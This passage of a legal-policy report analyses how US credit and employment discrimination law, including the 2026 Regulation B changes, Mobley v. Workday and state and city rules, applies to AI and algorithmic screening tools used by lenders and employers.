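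This weakens both versions of Regulation B. A borrower can ask a court to disregard the 2026 rule, but cannot win just by citing the 1977 rule. Some commenters argued that the older reading still deserves great weight because the Federal Reserve adopted it soon after Congress passed the law. The Justice Department replies that judges must still decide what the law means, even when an agency's interpretation is early and consistent. One industry commenter cited *Loper Bright* in asking the CFPB to delete the effects test without replacing it. The CFPB added the new sentence anyway, but acknowledged that the courts' interpretation is final.

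### The two suits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs sell discrimination testing to lenders. BLDS carries out statistical analyses, and SolasAI makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. Both say they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. They are not neutral witnesses, because they need an injury of this kind to have the right to sue. Their accounts are still early evidence that some lenders pay for less testing when they expect less liability.

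The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread the ECOA and made the rule improperly. They object to a 32-day comment period that included Thanksgiving, to the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis, and to the authority of its acting director, Russell Vought. If they win only on a procedural point, the old wording could return without a court deciding what the ECOA means.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case without a trial, mainly on the documents from the rulemaking. The plaintiffs' opening brief was due on 29 September and the CFPB's on 10 November. The plaintiffs' reply is due on 22 December and the CFPB's last brief on 12 January 2027, so a decision is unlikely before then. An appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, which may not favor the plaintiffs. In *Garcia v. Johanns*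 (2006), that court assumed that the ECOA might allow disparate impact claims, but noted that the statute has no language about effects.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. They are challenging the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The NCLC is among their lawyers. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. An appeal would go to a different circuit than one in the first suit, so the two suits could produce conflicting decisions.

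Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the agency. That forecast seems reasonable, given the weight the Court now puts on statutory text. Lenders are subject to the new Regulation B until a court sets the rule aside.

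### Four claims against one model

Suppose a lender asks applicants to explain in writing any gap in their income. A language model reads each file and marks down people whose English suggests they learned it as adults, though nobody at the lender asked it to. The lender approves 46% of applicants of Mexican origin and 60% of everyone else, the same rates as the medium-sized lender in the previous section.

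Disparate treatment under the ECOA is still illegal for every kind of loan. If a manager had told the model to penalise clumsy English in order to keep out Mexican applicants, the lender would be liable. The Justice Department accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it expects the trait to track a protected one. But here nobody picked a trait. In the department's view, the protected trait must be a "conscious factor in the creditor's decision", and it can't be one if the lender doesn't know what its model reacts to.

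The case would be harder to dismiss if the model approved the same file, with the same clumsy English, under an English surname. The Justice Department also describes causation as whether the decision would change if the protected trait were different. This test and the "conscious factor" test usually give the same result for a human loan officer, but they can give different results for a language model because the applicant's apparent origin may change the output without anyone at the lender intending it. It is unclear which test a court would apply.

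If the lender then discovers the 14-point gap and keeps using the model, its knowledge of the gap is usually not enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. The gap could still serve as evidence of intent. Lenders asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts.

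Some cases cannot proceed without a disparate impact theory. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ECOA against car dealers and other businesses, had accused the dealership group Asbury of discriminating against black and Latino customers, but it dropped the ECOA count in 2025. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency had no evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only on a disparate impact theory, which would have been contrary to the executive order.

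A private disparate impact claim under the ECOA would suit the writing-style model better, because it requires no intent. The applicant would first have to persuade the court that the CFPB is wrong about the statute. That argument probably has the best chance in the Ninth Circuit, where some trial courts have treated *Miller* as binding. The applicant would then challenge the scoring of prose, and the lender would have to show that writing style helps to predict repayment. The applicant could propose a model that extracts dates and amounts from the explanation and ignores the wording.

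A court that rejects the CFPB's reading might still not award damages. The ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could argue that this protection covers decisions made after 21 July 2026.

If the loan is a mortgage, the applicant can avoid these problems by suing under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home equity loans and loans for repairs. The Act prohibits discrimination based on national origin, and *Inclusive Communities*, which allows disparate-impact claims under the Act, binds every lower court. The applicant would still have to show that the gap comes from how the model scores writing, not from differences in income or debt. If the lender used the same model for car loans and it produced the same 14-point gap, applicants would have no secure federal claim for disparate impact.

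The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* explains that HUD thought it should leave the matter to judges because, after *Loper Bright*, a court might give its interpretation no special weight. The repeal was still a proposal in mid-2026, and it is unclear whether HUD has completed it since. Either way, borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims, because these come from the statute and the Supreme Court's decision. But borrowers are losing federal help in bringing them. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) lists HUD among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact.

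The fourth possible claim comes from consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair practices by most businesses, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids them in consumer finance. Gillis and colleagues matched the elements of unfairness with those of disparate impact. The table applies their comparison to the writing-style model.

| Element | Disparate impact | Unfairness | Application to the writing-style model |
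|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A disparity between groups | Substantial injury to consumers | Impact: the 14-point gap. Unfairness: the cost of losing a loan or paying more for one |
| Justification | A business reason | Consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury | Impact: style predicts repayment. Unfairness: applicants could have had their text edited |
| Weighing | A less discriminatory alternative | Benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury | Impact: a model that reads only the facts. Unfairness: faster or cheaper loans for everyone |

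It is harder to decide here than in most discrimination cases whether the applicant could have avoided the injury. Regulators and scholars have argued that nobody can reasonably avoid discrimination, since people cannot change their race, but an applicant can ask a friend or a chatbot to correct their prose. Applicants have little reason to do so, however, if they don't know a model is scoring their style.

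The two laws can also require disparities of different sizes. In one simulation, Gillis and colleagues trained models on German credit records and compared approval rates for men and women. They supposed that disparate impact requires a gap of 10 percentage points and that substantial injury requires 15. Their baseline model's gap fell between these thresholds, so it counted as disparate impact but not as substantial injury. The same would be true of the lender with the 14-point gap. Neither threshold is law, though, and substantial injury could require the smaller gap where a small disparity seriously injures a few people.

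Federal agencies have stopped using unfairness law against discrimination. In 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas struck down that part of its manual in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. The FTC brought its first such claim in October 2022, against the car dealer Passport Automotive. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it would bring no more, and that it would also stop pursuing disparate impact under the ECOA. It argues that, unlike a discrimination law, the ban on unfair practices doesn't name protected groups or a particular sector, and that it gives no test for when a disparity is justified.

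The FTC's statement does not bind courts, and a future commission could withdraw it. But consumers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so for now an applicant who wants to challenge the writing-style model as unfair must rely on state law. Every state has a statute on unfair or deceptive practices, and consumers can generally sue under it, but Gillis and colleagues report that seven states exempt most lenders.

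## How does US employment law apply to AI screening of job applicants?

Rejected job applicants have a firmer legal footing than rejected borrowers. But they have to work out whom to sue, because the employer decides whom to interview and a vendor often supplies the software that ranks the applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case, job seekers have sued the vendor but none of the employers. The case has been before a federal court in San Francisco since February 2023. The main rulings so far only settle which claims can go ahead, and no court has found that Workday's tools had a disparate impact.

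### What the plaintiffs allege

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin (2024) summarizes the complaint of Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and he received a rejection each time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m., and the rejection came less than an hour later.

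Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically black college for men. Software could infer his race, sex and approximate age from that line. Many employers also made him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He says people with depression are likely to do worse on these tests. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff, which could make them favor similar applicants. Workday disputes this, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

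In July 2024 Lin ruled that Mobley had a plausible disparate impact claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she relied on the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation about training data. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

Rejections alone are weak evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. But if each application had a 2% chance, 13% of them would get no offer, and an applicant's chances can be that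 low for many reasons besides discrimination. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but an employer's own fixed rule, such as a required licence, could have triggered it.

### When is a vendor liable?

Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday is not an employment agency on the facts alleged. An employment agency "procures" employees, meaning it finds candidates for an employer. Mobley found the job postings himself and did not deal with Workday until he applied, as Labor and Employment Law Insights' *California Court Finds That HR Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Can Be Liable* (2024) explains.

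But the three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Following appeals courts in other parts of the country, Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer gives it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Mobley alleges that Workday's customers gave it such tasks. Workday pointed to *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin thought that decision's reasoning did not apply to Workday, which is not an employee with limited resources and allegedly does not work under its customers' tight control.

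At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, and that the employers who buy it do not know this. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a strong argument for the ruling, although other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge.

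An employer remains liable for its own hiring even when its vendor is also liable. The Supreme Court warned in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) that employers cannot avoid Title VII by delegating discriminatory programs to someone else.

### One tool, many employers

The next dispute was whether applicants to different employers could sue together. The ADEA allows a "collective action", which people must choose to join, unlike a class action for damages, which normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts grant preliminary certification almost routinely. Courts look more closely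 later, once both sides have exchanged evidence.

People who sue together usually have to show that the same policy harmed them. Workday argued there was no such policy, because each employer decides whether to turn on Workday's AI features and how to use the results. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and a résumé, compares them, and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said this rating was not a recommendation.

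Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system itself as the common policy. To belong to the collective, an applicant must meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

This definition excludes anyone whose application was assessed only against criteria the employer chose. Lin wrote that Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants by age. She left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation.

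Suppose a bank in Chicago and a bank in San Francisco both turn on the rating feature. Each has 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones, and at each bank the tool rates 420 older applicants and 600 younger ones "good" or "strong". The Chicago bank interviews exactly those people. Recruiters in San Francisco ignore the ratings, read every file and interview 300 people from each group.

| | Chicago bank | San Francisco bank |
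|---|---|---|
| Older applicants rated "good" or "strong" | 42% | 42% |
| Younger applicants rated "good" or "strong" | 60% | 60% |
| Ratio of ratings | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of interview rates | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The court can use the same evidence for both banks if it looks at ratings, but it must analyse each bank separately if it looks at interviews. Lin's reasoning favours looking at ratings, because she described the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, whether or not the applicant would have got the job. Older applicants in San Francisco could therefore join the collective even though the ratings did not stop them from getting interviews there. They would find it much harder to win damages, and Lin acknowledged that an applicant's qualifications could matter at that stage.

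The problem is harder if the tool adapts to each employer. Mobley alleges that another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, detects which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. The ratings themselves would then differ between the two banks. Lin answered that most large disparate impact cases include regions or divisions where a policy does less harm, or none, and that plaintiffs can still use statistics to prove its overall effect. Workday says the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but it had offered no evidence of this when Lin ruled.

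In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions, which local managers had decided at their own discretion, but it said that a biased test for all applicants would be different. Lin cited that passage. Candidate Skills Match looks more like a test than like a manager's discretion, at least if it rates everyone the same way.

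A general-purpose language model would be harder to classify. If an employer asks it for applicants with two years' experience as a teller, the employer has supplied the criterion and the model works much like a spreadsheet, but if the employer asks for "the best candidates", the model has to supply the criteria. Many prompts probably combine the two kinds of request, so a court might have to compare prompts before deciding whether applicants to different employers faced a common policy.

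### Does the ADEA protect applicants from disparate impact?

The age claim also faces a legal objection that does not affect the race claim. Title VII's disparate impact provision refers to "employees or applicants for employment", but the ADEA's matching provision mentions only "employees". In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the full Eleventh and Seventh Circuits concluded that the ADEA lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job limited to people with three to seven years' experience.

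On 6 March 2026 Lin took the opposite view, as her court had in a 2017 case. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday relied partly on Congress's failed attempts to amend the ADEA to cover applicants, but Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also argued that the 2017 decision was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' duty to defer to agencies. Lin found that the decision had not depended on deference. She added that courts may still give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding position that applicants can bring these claims.

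Two full appeals courts have reached the conclusion that Workday wanted, so the employment lawyer Bussing seems too dismissive in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, which calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and the ruling no great event. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July because an appeal would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit will therefore probably not consider the question until the trial court has finished. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday, the federal age claim will fail regardless of the evidence.

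### Suing a California company under California law

The plaintiffs also have claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although many of them live elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states. In March Lin dismissed these claims because the complaint did not connect the events to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and controls its tools at its California headquarters, and that applicants are scored and rejected there too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let the claims proceed on 22 June 2026.

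The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that Workday's customers broke California law. If other courts agree with Lin, a vendor based in California could be liable under that law to applicants across the country. The California claims would survive if the Ninth Circuit ruled against applicants under the ADEA, or if the Supreme Court adopted the Justice Department's narrow reading of Title VII.

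The June ruling also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. She alleges that hiring algorithms can treat career gaps and medical leave as proxies for illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) correctly reports that Lin refused to dismiss this theory, but Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin did not decide whether the tools can detect illness or whether they detected hers.

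| Claim or theory against Workday | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on black applicants and women | Proceeding; Lin has not decided whether to certify a class |
| Disparate impact on applicants aged 40 and over (ADEA) | Proceeding; Workday has asked Lin to break up the collective |
| Disparate impact on disabled applicants | Proceeding; Lin has not decided whether to certify a class |
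| Claims under California law | Proceeding since June 2026 |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Lin dismissed it in June 2026 because the plaintiff had no permission to add it |
| Intentional race and age discrimination | Lin dismissed it in July 2024 |
| Liability as an employment agency | Lin rejected it in July 2024 |
| Liability as an employer that screens its own applicants | Lin struck it out in June 2026 because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |

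### Who has the evidence?

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how the tools rated applicants from different groups. Much of that information is stored on Workday's servers but belongs to its customers. In 2025 Lin expected Workday to be able to obtain the data it needed to notify applicants, because its contracts contain an exception for court orders. A year later a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data as evidence. She held that the exception did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. The plaintiffs have also subpoenaed customers, but Maatman and colleagues report that some told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

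Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday has told the public that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. The plaintiffs therefore cannot check whether the results support Workday's statement.

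On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed certification on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It says the three features now at issue came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer set them up differently. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

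The missing ages are a serious problem, though they are missing partly because of who holds the data. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages. Workday also makes a weaker argument based on the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This undermines any inference from rejections alone, but most applications fail whether or not the employer uses the features. A useful test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at each kind of employer.

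Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She may also consider whether the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent a class adequately. In January 2026 she said the evidence indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

### The EEOC's retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, arguing that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs (*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*). The agency's brief cited its guidance on measuring adverse impact from hiring software. The EEOC later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

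In September 2025, following Executive Order 14281, the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC for dropping her complaint that the company's quotas harmed women more than men by leaving no time for bathroom breaks. In November, a federal judge dismissed the suit because Cross had no legal standing to challenge the agency's decision, and noted that she could sue Amazon herself.

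Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC, even if it won't investigate. Under Title VII and the ADA, they then need a notice of their right to sue. Under the ADEA, they don't need a notice and can sue 60 days after filing the charge. Without an EEOC investigation, they lose an investigator that can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. This loss matters especially in AI screening, because applicants often don't know that software rated them. Claims Journal reports that experts cite applicants' lack of awareness as one reason there have been few lawsuits so far.

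The EEOC's policy change could also weaken the age claim. Lin gave weight to the agency's view of the ADEA partly because the agency had long held it. If the EEOC reversed its position, courts would have less reason to rely on the old one, although the new one would lack the same history.

### Banks as employers

Crosman reported that scores of US banks use Workday's personnel software. Workday is the only defendant in *Mobley*, but one of its main defences is that its customers decide whom to reject. If the court accepts that defence, later plaintiffs will have more reason to sue the customers. Even if the court rejects it, a bank can be liable for its own hiring alongside the vendor.

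A bank's exposure depends first on whether it has turned on the AI features, and also on its location and how recruiters use the ratings. By Workday's count, fewer than one in five of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned them on. The Chicago bank in the earlier example interviews older applicants at 70% of the rate for younger ones, but applicants in the Seventh Circuit, which includes Chicago, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Its older applicants could still try to join the collective action against Workday in California.

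If the Chicago bank had the same gap between black and white applicants, black applicants could sue it under Title VII. The bank would then have to show that the software's ratings were job-related and necessary for its business, even though it did not design the software and may not be able to inspect it.

Duane Morris advises employers to review their vendor contracts for warranties, audit rights and indemnities (promises by the vendor to cover certain losses). An indemnity may cover a bank's defence or settlement, but an applicant can still sue the bank. Audit rights are probably more useful before a dispute, because they can let the bank examine the tool before relying on it.

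The bank can also test its own hiring results. Maatman and colleagues recommend that lawyers direct these tests so that privilege protects the results, as it protected Workday's. However, a bank generally cannot use favourable results in its defence while withholding the underlying tests from the plaintiffs.

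## What do US states and cities require?

State laws now cover much of what federal agencies have stopped enforcing. California, New York and New Jersey have written disparate impact into law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths*, and Illinois has since done the same. State rules matter most for car loans, credit cards and business loans, where the 2026 change to Regulation B left borrowers without a secure federal disparate-impact claim.

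Most state disparate impact rules apply to any practice with a discriminatory effect, whether it involves a scorecard, a language model or a loan officer's habits. They do not mention AI. A few newer laws regulate automated tools specifically, and whether they apply usually depends on how much the tool's output influences the decision. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Decisions | Status | Does it cover a model that only recommends or summarises? | Testing |
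|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts settlement with Earnest | Student loans | Binds Earnest only | Recommends: yes. Summarises: unclear | Required every year and after certain events |
| New Jersey disparate impact rule | Hiring, housing, home loans | Adopted December 2025; lenders are suing | Probably both | Not required, but useful evidence |
| Illinois Civil Rights Safeguard Act | Hiring and credit | Starts 1 June 2027 | Both, if the practice has a discriminatory effect | Not required, but useful evidence |
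| California AB 801 | Mortgages | Became law 30 September 2026 | Depends on the discrimination law the examiner applies | The state examines lenders |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Enforced since July 2023 | Recommends: only if it carries enough weight. Summarises: probably not | Required every year |
| California employment regulations | Hiring and other employment decisions | In force since October 2025 | Both, if the output helps a person decide | Not required, but counts as evidence |
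| Illinois law on AI in employment | Hiring and other employment decisions | In force since January 2026 | Both | Not required |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Hiring, lending and other fields | Due to start 1 January 2027 | Recommends: if it materially influences the decision. Summarises: unclear | Not required |

### Massachusetts and the Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The allegations in the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, concern scorecards and human underwriters rather than language models, but several would apply to one with little change.

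Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the average default rate at the applicant's college. An applicant could score lower and pay more because others from their college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, though the settlement contains no figures for the gap. Until June 2023, Earnest also rejected every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, without considering whether they could repay.

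Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest then designed the model for its new student loans, at least in part, to replicate these decisions. She also alleged that some rejection letters gave the wrong reason, because employees had to choose from a menu that left out the educational variables.

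The most far-reaching allegation is that Earnest acted unfairly by failing to test its models for disparate impact. Massachusetts has a general ban on unfair business practices, much like the federal law that the FTC has stopped using against discrimination. On this theory, a state could pursue a lender for never testing its model, even if nobody had measured a disparity. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Attorney General also relied partly on the ECOA, which would be harder now that Regulation B has changed.

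Under the settlement, Earnest must test its underwriting models and its automatic rejection rules every year. It must also identify events that trigger an extra test, such as an update to a model or a credible complaint from an employee. A lender that had the same obligation and used a vendor's language model would need to know whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model. For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision and price, and the borrower's later repayment history. A plaintiff would need these records to work out which stage of a process caused a disparity.

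The settlement defines a model broadly enough to include systems whose recommendations influence lending. It is less clear whether the definition covers systems that only produce summaries. Under the settlement, a person who verifies income or validates documents is doing administrative work, not judging creditworthiness, and a lender could argue that a language model doing the same work is not underwriting either.

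Earnest may no longer use college default rates or school rankings as inputs. Compliance is easy to check in a scorecard. But a language model given the whole application also receives the college's name, and it may have learned the college's reputation from its training data even if no one supplies a ranking.

### New Jersey's rule and the lenders' lawsuit

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted its rule on 15 December 2025. It covers employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in federal court on 3 September 2026, as Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports. According to the association, the rule makes three things easier for a person who challenges a lender:

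- They can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
- They do not have to show that the gap is large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

This is an opponent's description, but if it is right, even the small lender from the earlier example could face a claim, although its gap was not statistically significant. Using census figures is less new than the association suggests, since the Supreme Court accepted them in *Griggs*. Shifting the burden of proof on alternatives is a bigger change, because a lender would have to rule out options that nobody had proposed.

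New Jersey officials have said the rule's provisions on automated tools apply to lending, according to the complaint. The state's January 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination covers tools that automate all or part of a human decision. That would include tools that make recommendations, and probably those that write summaries that replace an underwriter's own reading. The association says every member lending in New Jersey must now pay to check its underwriting, pricing and servicing for uneven results, though the duty to do so is indirect.

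The suit claims that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides it. Both claims rest on the argument that lenders will make race-conscious decisions to avoid liability, which a later section examines. The ECOA weakens the second claim because it generally allows state laws that protect applicants more than it does. But the Fair Housing Act invalidates state laws that require or permit what it forbids, so the association points to a passage in the rule that lets an interest in diversity justify a challenged practice. The court may strike down that passage alone. The association has asked it to strike down at least the parts on housing and home lending if it does not strike down the whole rule. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the suit.

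### New credit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than New Jersey by extending disparate impact to credit in general, including credit cards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744*, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, became law on 31 July 2026. It prohibits "criteria or methods" that have a discriminatory effect unless they are necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest that no less discriminatory practice could serve.

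The Act assigns the burden of proof in employment cases in the same order as Title VII, but does not specify who bears it in credit cases. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) interprets this omission as placing the whole burden on the lender, including proof that no better alternative exists. That interpretation is reasonable given the contrast between the two sections, but a court could also conclude that the legislature left the question open. The article adds that the Act does not expressly require an alternative to be reasonable or cost-effective.

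If the Illinois Act covers the lender whose language model marks down clumsy English, the lender's car loan applicants could challenge the scoring of their prose. The lender would then have to justify using the model instead of a version that reads only dates and amounts. On Consumer Finance Monitor's reading, the other version's higher cost would not be a sufficient reason. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, whether the Act applies to lenders other than traditional banks may be disputed.

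Lenders have until 1 June 2027 to prepare, according to both the official text and the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor gives the date as 1 January 2027, which appears to be a mistake.

California's AB 801, the California Fair Lending Examination Act, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026). It requires the state's financial regulator to examine the banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders it supervises at least once every four years for compliance with laws against discrimination in mortgage lending. An earlier version would have rated lenders on how well they served communities of colour and people on low incomes, with penalties of up to $100,000. The final version keeps the examiners' findings confidential, although the regulator can share them with law enforcement.

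These examinations partly replace the federal ones that ended in 2025, but a federal agency is the main supervisor of the largest national banks. The Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce fair lending law but cannot demand its records outside a lawsuit.

AB 801 does not create a new test for disparate impact or require lenders to run their own tests. An examiner would have to use existing law, and California's is stronger for mortgages than for other credit. Consumer Finance Monitor cites both the Fair Employment and Housing Act and the Unruh Civil Rights Act as bases for claims about discriminatory effects. The Fair Employment and Housing Act is the safer basis because the California Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) that Unruh claims generally require intentional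 discrimination.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known US attempt to make employers test hiring software and publish the results. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The vendor can commission the audit, and employers that use the same tool can sometimes share one.

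The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{highest such share in any group}}.$$

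Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can be a poor guide to what happens in hiring. Suppose a model scores 200 men and 200 women, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The shares are 52% and 48%, so the published ratio for women is 0.92. But if the recruiter reads only the 30 highest-scoring applications, and 21 are from men and nine from women, then 10.5% of the men and 4.5% of the women have their applications read, a ratio of 0.43.

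Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help a plaintiff. The audits do not have to cover age or disability, which are central to the *Mobley* case.

The law covers a language model's rankings or recommendations of candidates, but the city's rules require an audit only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by treating an AI ranking as one of several equally weighted factors. A written summary does not seem to be covered, because the law refers to simplified output such as a score or a classification.

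Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider cannot tell whether either is true.

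The city has done little to find violations of the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces it. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of the calls were misdirected.

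### Hiring rules in California and Illinois

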